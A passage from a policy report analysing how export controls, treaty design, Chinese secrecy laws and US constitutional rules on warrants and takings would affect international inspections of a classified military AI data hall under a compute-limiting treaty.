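A separate section of the eCFR, *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, also limits GOV. Under its July 2026 text, only paragraph (b) of GOV is available for advanced chips and their technology when the destination is a country such as China. So even if BIS added the AI inspectorate's name to paragraph (d), it would also have to amend this section to cover chip technology that needed a license for the Chinese inspector.

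### What an AI inspectorate could use today

GOV has no paragraph for an AI inspectorate, and its paragraphs for the IAEA and the OPCW would not cover one. GOV also treats some international bodies like cooperating governments, but only if every member is on the list of those governments. The regulation gives the United Nations as an example of a body that does not qualify. An inspectorate with China as a member would not qualify either, because China is not on the list.

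It could, however, use paragraph (b), which covers US government programs. One part allows a company to export items in support of an agreement between the United States and an international organization, if the agreement is in force and the company has a contract with a federal agency to provide the items. The head of the agency responsible for the agreement, or a designee, must also authorize the export in writing, naming the items, the recipients and any limits on what foreigners may learn. A simpler part authorizes exports that the Defense Department or the Energy Department requests or directs in writing. Since "items" in the EAR include technology, a Defense Department letter could cover what inspectors learned about Hall D's commercial equipment.

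This would be enough for a single visit, but it is a weak basis for a permanent inspection system. Each letter would depend on an agency's willingness to write it, and BIS can suspend any license exception without notice. BIS alone could therefore delay inspections that the United States had promised to allow. A dedicated exception for AI inspectors would be more dependable, though BIS could withdraw it too unless Congress prevented that.

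No exception in the EAR can authorize the release of ITAR technical data. The closest ITAR counterpart to paragraph (b) comes from the Arms Export Control Act, which requires no license for exports by or for a US agency if they are for its official use or for a foreign aid or sales program. Since an inspection is neither aid nor a sale, government lawyers would have to argue that carrying out a treaty is official use. The argument is reasonable when a federal escort explains the technical data to inspectors, but weaker when a company engineer does.

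The ITAR also exempt technical data, including classified data, that a company discloses on the Defense Department's written instructions. That exemption could cover three of the inspectors, provided none has ever been a citizen of an embargoed country. It would not cover the Chinese inspector, because it does not apply to countries listed in section 126.1.

### Equipment coming in and data going out

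Inspectors would probably prefer to bring their own instruments, since the host could have tampered with borrowed ones. Getting them into the country is fairly easy under these rules, because the EAR do not control imports. The State Department would regulate the temporary import of an instrument on the Munitions List, but an ordinary power meter would not be on that list.

Taking the instruments home is harder, because everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, including a meter that inspectors brought in only days earlier. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists the return of foreign equipment after repair as an example of an export. Most simple meters would need no license, but a very fast signal recorder might be on Commerce's control list. The inspectorate should therefore have each instrument classified under the EAR before it arrives, so that customs officers do not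 hold the instrument and its stored readings on the way out.

US security officials might not let an instrument leave the site once it had been in Hall D, because they could not be sure what it had recorded. The company might then keep the instrument there, or destroy its memory after both sides had copied the agreed figures.

Exporting the data is separate from exporting the device. Export law restricts where a file can be sent only if the file reveals controlled technology. Sending such a file requires permission for the country that receives it, and the inspectorate would need further permission to pass it on to a member state. The inspector in Hall D and the analyst in Vienna may therefore need separate permissions for the same reading.

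Under the EAR, sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong encryption protects it end to end and no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The sender must not store it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An inspectorate in Vienna could therefore keep an encrypted file while the company kept the key, and ask for the file to be opened only if a dispute arose. Giving the inspectorate the key would then be treated like giving it the technology. The rule would not cover Hall D's readings, which are classified.

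### Why a license does not replace disclosure authority

Even if BIS licensed all four inspectors to learn about the servers in Hall D, the company still could not tell them a chip count classified Secret, because BIS has no power to release the Defense Department's classified information.

An ITAR license comes closer to being sufficient, since it can cover classified technical data and sometimes serve as the disclosure authorization. The company still needs the contract term and the intelligence agency's consent for any data belonging to the agency.

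An agency may agree to disclose a fact about its own system without considering export law. If the fact is technical data, the cloud company also needs a license or an exemption. Without one, the company could break the law by doing what the agency, its customer, asked.

The Defense Department could deal with much of this in one letter. For the main part of Hall D, the letter could authorize the disclosure and give a written instruction valid under both sets of export rules. It would have to list the facts the company may reveal, the people who may receive them and the countries to which those recipients may send them. For the Chinese inspector, the letter would be enough only if the list contained no ITAR technical data and the 2026 ban on access to the department's clouds did not apply.

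## Choosing treaty terms for classified sites

US officials could lift most of the restrictions on Hall D, but nothing yet obliges them to. A treaty could require it, to an extent that would depend on the wording. Negotiators have four broad options for classified sites. They can leave the sites out. They can include them but let the host refuse an inspection. They can make the host admit inspectors on limited terms and prove by other means that whatever it keeps hidden complies with the treaty. Or they can give full access to a few people whom both sides have approved.

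Any terms that protect Hall D would also protect a military data hall in China, so American negotiators have to judge each option as both host and inspector.

### Leaving classified sites out

The best-known model for leaving sites out is the Additional Protocol the United States signed with the IAEA in 1998. It gives the agency more information about American civil nuclear work and more places to visit. Article 1.b contains a national security exclusion, a clause that lets a state keep chosen sites, activities or information outside inspection. Under the provisions Congress enacted to apply it, in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, the United States will neither allow inspections of anything "of direct national security significance" nor declare any information about it.

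The United States alone decides what qualifies for the exclusion, and the department concerned makes that decision. The exclusion can also cover a single kind of measurement. The government planned to use it to stop the IAEA from taking environmental samples at current and former nuclear weapons plants. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, the Defense Department could omit Hall D's 4,000 chips from the declaration and keep the inspectors out. It might also stop them from reading the meter at the shared substation.

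If the treaty excluded classified sites, no agency would have to make a disclosure decision or amend a contract, and the ban on Chinese access to the department's clouds would not matter. The exclusion would probably also make it easier to win the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require.

The nuclear precedent is a poor fit for an AI treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, and the U.S. Code describes U.S. acceptance of the inspection protocol as "completely voluntary". The United States accepted inspections largely to encourage countries without nuclear weapons to do the same. An American weapons plant excluded from inspection could not hide a breach, because the United States had not promised to stop making nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would limit the United States itself, and a secret military data hall is one of the likelier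 places for a breach.

The protocol also has a milder provision, Article 1.c, which lets the United States use managed access at a sensitive place instead of excluding it. The government expected this to help where unclassified civil work shared an installation with classified work, which is roughly the situation of Halls A, B and C.

### How much computing an exclusion could hide

Suppose that the treaty excludes a classified hall larger than Hall D, with 15,000 AI chips. With the chip speed and 40 percent use already assumed for Hall D, it could perform in 90 days:

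15,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly five times the 10²⁵ threshold in the example treaty. Some proposed limits are much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft of an AI treaty. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and ban further training of an existing model above 10²³. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ for the models it covers.

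The table shows how long each hall would take to reach these thresholds if it did nothing else.

| Threshold in operations | What it triggers | Hall with 15,000 chips | Hall D, with 4,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring in the MIRI draft | 28 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| 10²³ | The MIRI draft's ban on further training of an existing model | 4.6 hours | 17 hours |
| 10²⁴ | The MIRI draft's ban on any training run | 1.9 days | 7.2 days |
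| 10²⁵ | Notice under the example treaty | 19 days | 72 days |
| 10²⁶ | Coverage by California's SB 53 | 193 days | About 2 years |

A data hall that is busy answering analysts' questions could do all this only if its customers gave up their chips. If the treaty excluded the hall, nobody outside could tell whether they had done so.

The MIRI draft requires states to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues chose that number partly because 16 chips would need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Excluding one hall of 15,000 similar chips would exempt more than 900 times as much computing power as the declaration threshold.

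Negotiators could instead cap the exclusion at a fixed number of chips. To keep a year-long run below 10²⁵ operations, the cap would be:

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million) ≈ 790 chips

The 800 chips in Hall D's back room would exceed a cap of 790 chips. With a limit of 10²⁴, the cap would be only 79 chips. It would have to cover the whole country, because a developer might spread one run across many small halls. It would also have to count computing power instead of chips, since newer chips are faster. A national cap of 790 chips might protect one or two intelligence rooms, but it would fall far short of covering the Defense Department's classified clouds. Other parties could check compliance only indirectly, by accounting for the country's chips everywhere else.

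### Inspection with a right to refuse

A treaty can cover classified sites but let the host refuse inspections. The host must still declare each site and answer each request, so everyone can see when it refuses. This is better than excluding the sites, since the other side may never hear about an exclusion. But inspectors learn little from a refusal, because a cheating state will refuse and an honest state with secrets may refuse too.

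The United States gave itself a right to refuse chemical inspections, although the treaty does not provide one. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party that suspects a breach can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another party's territory. The United States had proposed this idea itself. In 1984, Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva with inspections that no state could refuse. But in 1998, Congress passed an implementing act with an exception, now 22 U.S.C. § 6727. The president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests.

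This power is hard to reconcile with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, each party "shall permit" a challenge inspection. Only the Executive Council of the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, can stop one, and only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

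While Congress was still considering the exception, Smithson wrote in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that it "directly contradicts" what the United States had accepted, and warned that other countries would use the same loophole to refuse American inspection requests. Masahiko Asada, in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, agreed that a refusal on these grounds would be a breach. Under a long-standing principle of international law, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty.

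The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex lets a host country limit a challenge inspection but not cancel it. The annex is as binding as the convention's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Paragraph 41 of the convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the host a right to take measures "necessary to protect national security", which is the best defense of the president's power to refuse an inspection. But the same paragraph obliges the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", and the next one requires it to offer other evidence whenever it gives less than full access. A president who closed one room and offered other evidence would probably comply with the convention, but one who turned the whole team away would put the United States in breach, even though US law allows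 the refusal.

No president had faced this choice when Asada wrote, about eight years after the convention took effect, because no state had requested a challenge inspection. Asada thought the denial power might be one reason. If the United States challenged Iran, for example, Iran might respond by challenging the United States, and the president would have to admit the inspectors or break the treaty. Washington also worried about revealing its intelligence sources, and about an inspection that found nothing and seemed to clear a guilty state.

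In April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed chemical weapons sites in Syria, which had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. According to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International asked why a government with such specific intelligence had not requested an inspection first.

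Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each initially block inspections of their own territory. The draft requires a host to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus, and the council would at first consist of those two countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring a large majority to stop an inspection and by keeping the accused state out of the decision.

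If negotiators want a right to refuse inspectors entry, they should write it into the treaty, so that it applies equally to both sides, and attach a penalty. For example, the treaty might allow each side two refusals a year and count every chip in a closed hall as training a model at full speed. Refusing entry to Hall D for 90 days would then count as a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

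### Limited access and other proof

The third option is managed access, the approach used in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random sample of rooms, which the inspectors choose. It must then make "every reasonable effort" to show that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected breach. Inspectors assess how much access and cooperation the host gave in their final report, so a host that hides too much will look bad even if they find nothing.

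For classified sites, this is the most promising of the four options, because the inspected state must still give an answer even where inspectors have no right to look. But an AI treaty could not simply copy the wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which protects secrets "not related to chemical weapons", such as a radar beside a suspected laboratory. In Hall D, the secrets and the evidence are largely the same facts: how many chips there are and what they are doing.

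The treaty would have to list the facts that a host must reveal even when they are classified. The list might include the number of chips and whether any run had crossed the threshold. The host could withhold the customer's name, the data and the model's purpose.

The treaty must also specify what happens if the host makes every reasonable effort and inspectors still cannot tell whether it is complying. Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, an international technical body would choose verification methods for each data center. A sensitive facility might get more automated monitoring, "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" and tighter security rules for those who do enter. But if the technical body concluded that its methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

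Scher and colleagues recognize that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but say that inspectors would still have to verify their data centers and that special treatment could weaken the agreement if other parties thought it unfair. For Hall D, the Defense Department would have to give the technical body proof it accepted or shut down a network its forces were using. In practice, the United States and China could each avoid such a choice, because each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions.

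Other parts of the draft would be harder to apply to a classified hall. Before any training run above 10²² operations, the operator must give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The draft counts fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with new data, as training. Hall D would cross the threshold in less than two hours, so the intelligence agency might have to show a Chinese inspector its reports before training a model on them.

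The draft lets staff review data on site but forbids inspectors to take any away. In a challenge inspection, inspectors may pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. But another provision requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. China would therefore get power readings from Hall D, and the 2026 ban on access to the department's clouds may forbid this. To include classified halls in the treaty, a drafter would have to remove the requirement to share everything.

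Some of the difficulty depends on where states put their chips. Harack and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) both propose keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities. The 1991 START treaty set a precedent by barring the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites. A similar rule would help with a commercial data center on an air base, but it would do little for Hall D, where the most sensitive thing is the work running on the chips.

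### The bioweapons protocol

The United States has rejected an inspection system even when the system allowed the host to protect its secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. By 2001 they had a draft that required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The draft also included managed access, which let the host protect secrets during inspections.

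In July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States would not support the draft protocol and that further changes could not save it. He argued that inspections would do little to catch or deter cheating, because equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and that they would put American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The negotiations then collapsed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies had lobbied against a protocol during the 1990s because they also feared for their trade secrets.

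American officials could make both objections to an AI treaty, but the first would be weaker, at least for large halls. People can grow a dangerous germ in a small laboratory, but 15,000 AI chips at 1.4 kilowatts each need 21 megawatts and a building full of cooling equipment, so inspectors would have something large to find and count. Finding the chips would not be enough to show what they were doing.

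The second objection would be stronger in a classified data hall than in a drug factory, because military secrets would be at stake as well as commercial ones. Before the text was final, negotiators would need to show the agencies that each disclosure would provide a specific assurance about the other side. US officials rejected the bioweapons draft because they thought it offered too little in return for what it exposed.

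### Full access for a few agreed people

A treaty could limit who inspects a site instead of what inspectors see. Three or four people acceptable to both sides might open any server and read any log in Hall D, then report only whether the declaration was correct. They would get much better answers than a larger team looking at covered racks. The agencies could also make their disclosure decisions about named individuals.

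Existing treaties give the host some control over who inspects a site. The managed-access rules for chemical inspections allow a host, in exceptional cases, to admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of a site. Under the U.S. Code, the president can object to a proposed chemical inspector whose participation would pose a risk to national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the objection. In the MIRI draft, both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the team.

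A host with an unlimited veto over inspectors could effectively refuse inspection by rejecting people until no one qualified was left. Negotiators could prevent this by giving each side a fixed number of rejections, or by having both agree on a list of inspectors well before any dispute. But the list would be short, because inspectorates pay much less than AI companies. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

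The security objections are more serious. Anyone who had read the logs in Hall D would carry American military secrets home, and every major intelligence service would want to recruit or blackmail them. An agency that would not show its work to an uncleared American is unlikely to show it to a foreigner just because Beijing approves of them. China would have a problem too, because it would have to trust a one-line verdict from someone the United States had approved, without seeing the evidence.

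The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from serving on a challenge inspection team. If China had requested the inspection of Hall D, this rule would have excluded the team's Chinese member, and the company would not have had to decide whether the 2026 ban covered a Chinese citizen at the site. The requesting state may propose an observer instead. The inspected state can refuse, but the final report must record the refusal. Every party to the convention also receives the final report, so an AI treaty would still need rules on how much technical detail the report contained.

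### Who sends the inspectors

The inspectors might work for the other party or for an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined what past negotiators chose, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties.

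The best-known case of mutual inspection began under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what left the gate, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty did not let inspectors inside the factories. Checking the gate worked for missiles because they had to pass through it, but it would miss an AI model sent out of a data center over a cable.

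Given this record, a treaty between only the United States and China would probably use mutual inspection. Each government would trust its own experts, and neither would have to share its findings with dozens of other governments. But the inspectors visiting Hall D would then be Chinese officials, whom US disclosure policy, arms rules and the 2026 ban make hardest to admit. An international body could instead send inspectors from other countries, such as Brazil and Kenya, which would reduce most of the export problems.

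The figures come from a small sample of 33 treaties and show what negotiators agreed to, not what worked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues nonetheless recommend a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, modeled on the OPCW. They propose that it rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring and send inspectors when the monitoring detects something unusual. They found that institutional inspectors had used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the other party.

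They also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse one another. For a classified hall, an automatic trigger might give less offense than an accusation would. But military computing is irregular, and a crisis that kept every chip in Hall D busy for a month might trigger an inspection when the Defense Department least wanted inspectors there.

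A treaty could also use different inspectors for different sites. Daley imagines a technical secretariat, governed jointly by the United States and China, that would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and ask for managed access only if the evidence suggested a breach. Such a secretariat could send American and Chinese inspectors to commercial halls and only citizens of other countries to classified ones.

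### What China would have to open

China's laws create many of the same obstacles as American ones. Its State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, has three levels of secrecy and covers defense, science and technology, and economic development, among other subjects. The revision added protection for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. Officials can authorize the release of state secrets to foreigners under separate rules, so China, like the United States, has a legal route for admitting inspectors.

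The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extends beyond state secrets to other documents and data that concern national security and interests. A Chinese technician who gave an inspector a job log without clear authority could therefore be in serious trouble even if nobody had classified the log. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies in China need government approval before they give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. A treaty inspectorate may not be either of these, but a careful company would seek approval first. The law requires Chinese authorities to handle such requests under any relevant treaty, so an AI treaty could give them a basis for approval.

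The Chinese leadership could still allow inspections under these laws, but a company or local official would wait for written permission from above, as the American security manager would. The treaty should therefore require each government to issue that permission in advance. Otherwise inspectors could spend their whole visit waiting for it.

US export checks give some evidence of how inspections abroad work in practice. Commerce Department officials visit foreign companies to confirm that controlled American goods are where the exporter said they would be. In China, they arrange these visits through the Ministry of Commerce under a 2004 understanding. Delays were a persistent problem, and in February 2022 the department put 33 Chinese organizations on its Unverified List because it could not check them. Being on the list makes it harder for an organization to buy American goods.

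That October, the department set deadlines. If a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, the company would go on the Unverified List. After 60 more days, it could go on the Entity List, which cuts off far more trade. Cooperation then improved, and in August 2023 the department removed 27 Chinese organizations from the Unverified List after completing checks. So Chinese authorities have let American officials into Chinese companies when delay would lead to trade restrictions on a set schedule. But these were scheduled visits to commercial sites to look for particular American goods, so they are weak evidence of whether China would open a military data hall.

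Chemical inspections are a somewhat closer precedent. China declared former chemical weapons production facilities, and international inspectors had visited them by the time Smithson wrote, less than a year after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. But those facilities were no longer in use, so China had much less to protect than it would in a working military data hall.

The strongest American argument against excluding classified halls is that China could have a similar one. Each government decides what to classify, so if classified halls were exempt, China could remove a large training cluster from the treaty by putting it under military control and classifying it. The United States could do the same, but American companies, investors and journalists would make it harder to hide a big commercial project that suddenly became secret. The exemption would therefore probably be more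 useful to China, the more secretive state.

### Terms that might work at Hall D

Negotiators could choose different options for different parts of the hall. They could begin by requiring both countries to declare all their chips, including classified ones, but let them exchange the classified figures in confidence. The START treaty handled the locations and site diagrams of nuclear forces similarly, in an agreement that Scher and colleagues describe as classified. Once the Defense Department agreed to declare the 3,200 chips in the main part of Hall D, inspectors from third countries could count them without learning much more.

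Inspectors would have to rely on limited access and other evidence to find out whether a large training run was under way. The treaty would list the facts they could report and require the raw readings to stay at the site. If the company and the agencies could not provide enough evidence within a set time, the treaty might require them to idle some of the chips until they could. A military customer would accept this more easily than a complete shutdown, although it would still interrupt the customer's work.

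The 800 chips in the back room are the best candidates for an exclusion, because their number may be SCI. On the earlier assumptions, they would need almost exactly a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. Negotiators could exclude them if the two countries accepted a small national cap and the intelligence agency agreed to declare its share. If the agency refused, the treaty would have to use an assumed number of chips for the room, and China would have no reason to accept a low one.

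## Changing US law so that inspectors can be admitted

If the United States and China signed a treaty on those terms, the company could still turn inspectors away from Hall D. The contractor security rules, the export regulations and the 2026 ban on Chinese access to the Defense Department's clouds would all still be in force. The treaty would bind the United States, but domestic law would have to change before the government could make a cloud company admit inspectors or could protect a technician who explains a log to them.

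Agencies can make many of the changes by amending their own rules, and the president can make others by order. A few require Congress to act, and those are the most likely to cause long delays.

### Why a signature is not enough

Under the Constitution, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent to a treaty before the president can ratify it. They can attach conditions, which may change how inspections work. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 conditions, which the U.S. Senate (1997) made binding on the president. Under one of them, on search warrants, Clinton (1997) certified in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* that the government would get a criminal warrant for any challenge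 inspection that a site's owner refused. The convention itself does not require a warrant. The White House's *To the Senate of the United States* (1997) records that President Clinton promised to carry out the conditions "without prejudice to my Constitutional authorities", which left room to dispute them later.

An AI treaty could come out of the Senate with similar additions, so negotiators should show senators the terms for classified halls before signing.

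An AI treaty would almost certainly need legislation as well as ratification, because lawyers generally accept that a treaty alone cannot create a federal crime or spend public money. Some treaties take effect in American courts as soon as they are in force, but others do so only after Congress passes legislation to implement them. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), and also held that the president could not use a memorandum to make an unimplemented treaty binding on state courts.

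Instead of a treaty, the president could seek an agreement that both houses of Congress approve by ordinary legislation, as they did for the 1972 interim agreement that limited US and Soviet missiles. This would suit inspections because Congress could approve the agreement and change domestic law in the same bill. The president could also make an agreement alone, without a vote, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Act forbids officials to commit the United States to significant limits on its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is debatable whether AI chips in a military data hall are armaments, but opponents of the agreement would surely argue that they are.

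### The chemical weapons act as a model

The best model for an AI statute is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The act, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, makes the State Department the "national authority", which deals with the inspectorate and must authorize every inspection. An executive order in June 1999 divided up the rest of the work. The Commerce Department, for example, writes the rules for industry and obtains warrants. A similar order for AI could make Commerce responsible for the commercial halls, the Defense Department for the main part of Hall D, and the director of national intelligence for the back room. Inspectors would still need one office that could answer their requests, or each request might be passed among all three.

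Under the chemical act, the national authority must give the site's owner and operator written notice, within six hours of hearing from the inspectorate if possible. The notice includes the inspectors' names, the inspectorate's reasons for choosing the site and, for a challenge inspection, the requesting country's reasons. At Hall D, the agencies whose secrets are inside would need the same notice. An AI act should require this explicitly, because the chemical act covers only owners and operators.

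The escorts must include an FBI agent, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. But the act bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from escorting inspectors, presumably so that treaty inspections are not used to look for environmental or workplace safety violations. A cloud company would want similar protection from officials who audit its government contracts or investigate it for antitrust violations.

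Inspectors may examine anything on the premises that bears on compliance, including records. Unless the convention requires it, they may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data. An AI act could not copy that list unchanged. The exclusion for pricing would help protect classified chip counts, but a company could withhold the log of a training run by calling it "research data", and the log is some of the best evidence of a breach. It would be safer to give inspectors only the facts the AI treaty lists.

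The government and the inspectorate can settle many of these details in a facility agreement before an inspection. Under the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation*, such an agreement identifies the areas, computers and records at a site that inspectors may and may not examine. The owner can help the government prepare for the negotiations and, where practicable, observe them. An agreement for Hall D could specify which racks inspectors may open and where the power meter goes.

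The act also lists reasons for rejecting an individual inspector, including a risk to national security, involvement in terrorism, and any conduct that would be a felony under US law. An AI act might add recent work for a foreign intelligence service or a competing AI company.

No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory. An AI version of this rule could forbid inspectors to take home raw readings, photographs or removed chips, which would fit a treaty that kept raw readings on site. But China could pass the same law, and American analysts would then have to judge a Chinese data hall using only what their inspectors could work out inside it.

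### Consent, warrants and the Fourth Amendment

The chemical act lets an owner refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". The government must then get a warrant from a judge before inspectors can enter. Once the warrant is issued, anyone who deliberately blocks the inspection breaks the law.

This arrangement exists because the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches. In September 1975, an OSHA inspector asked to inspect the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. OSHA had received no complaint and had selected the firm for a routine visit. The manager, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector in because he had no warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal by five votes to three in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978).

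Under the decision, OSHA could still get a warrant without evidence of a violation. It could instead show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in an industry. A judge could also issue the warrant without telling the business, so that the inspection would be a surprise.

The chemical act uses this kind of "administrative" warrant for routine inspections. The judge must promptly issue it once the government shows, among other things, that the convention is in force, that the site is subject to routine inspection and that the inspectorate chose it by the agreed procedure. For some plants, the inspectorate must choose at random, weighing geography and what it already knows about each site.

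An AI treaty could use a similar lottery, weighted by the number of chips. Suppose the country has declared 2 million AI chips, of which the example campus has 40,000, or 2 percent. If the inspectorate makes 20 separate draws a year, the chance that it picks the campus at least once is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent

A judge could see that nobody had singled out the company. But the chemical act also limits many plant sites to one routine inspection a year. An AI act that copied this limit would prevent inspectors from checking seals every three months.

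If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the act requires a criminal warrant. To get one, the government must show probable cause, meaning specific grounds to believe that someone has broken the law. Suppose China asked for a challenge inspection because satellite images showed unusual heat from the campus. A judge might well rule that heat from a busy data center is not evidence of a crime. The United States would then have promised an inspection that its own courts would not allow. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this problem by letting a host take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access, and an AI treaty should do the same.

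The government would also have little time to persuade the judge. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the inspectorate gives the United States at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival, and the site has four hours to say whether it consents. The inspection can last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

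A criminal warrant also requires a suspected crime, so an AI act would have to criminalize training runs that the treaty forbids. Even then, a warrant would be awkward if the Defense Department had ordered the run, because the executive branch would be asking a judge to let it search for evidence against itself.

The Constitution probably does not require a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection. *Barlow's* allows an administrative warrant where there is specific evidence of a violation, and a treaty inspection is mainly meant to check a country's compliance, not to convict anyone. The criminal standard was largely a political choice by the Senate. But if inspectors might gather evidence for a prosecution, a court could require a criminal warrant.

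The Supreme Court has exempted some "closely regulated" industries, including liquor and firearms dealers, from the warrant rule. Congress should not count on this exception to cover AI data centers, even though cleared providers already accept security reviews, sometimes without notice. The exception depends on a long tradition of government supervision, and AI data centers are too new to have one. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court noted that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries.

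### Whose building is it?

The warrant rules may not apply to Hall D. *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (Bureau of Export Administration, 1999), the Commerce Department's first draft of its rules for industry, excluded Defense Department facilities. It defined government facilities as those the government owns or leases, including ones that contractors run.

If the Defense Department office leases Hall D, the department could probably treat it as a government facility and admit inspectors under the lease. If the office only buys computing as a service, which is the usual arrangement with a cloud company, Hall D is the company's private property and the company can demand a warrant. Because the rules for the same racks could depend on how the contract is written, an AI act should define "government facility" and say who must consent when the government uses only part of a building.

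### When access becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organizers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year.

The court also made exceptions that cover most treaty inspections. A lawful search takes no property from the owner, so a visit under a valid warrant should qualify. The government may also require access as a condition of a benefit such as a license, if the access is closely related to the benefit and in proportion to it. The court gave inspections of nuclear material as an example. Congress could use that exception by requiring a license to operate a large number of AI chips and making treaty access a condition of the license, though licensing would be a much bigger step than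 an inspection law.

Monitoring devices carry a greater risk of being a taking than visits do. *Cedar Point* repeats an earlier ruling that any permanent physical occupation of property, however small, is a taking. In the earlier case, New York had made a landlord accept a half-inch cable and two small boxes on a roof. A sealed monitoring device in one of Hall D's racks looks similar. The government could still install it, but might owe compensation, which could be no more than the rent on a few inches of rack unless the company showed that the device had driven away customers.

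Leaked trade secrets could cost the United States far more, because the chemical act, as set out in the U.S. Code, lets a company sue the government if an inspector leaks its proprietary information. Once the company makes a plausible initial case, the government has to disprove it. The act also directs the government to recover the money from those responsible, and provides for at least ten years of sanctions against an inspector who made the United States liable. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak could face five years of sanctions, including a cutoff of arms sales and economic aid. The cutoff would hardly deter China, which gets little of either from the United States.

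If Congress copied this system for AI, the government could owe very large damages. The weights of one frontier model may be worth billions of dollars, and the government might be unable to defend itself in open court if the evidence came from Hall D. Capping damages, or barring inspectors from handling weights, would make the legislation easier to pass.

### What the nuclear act does differently

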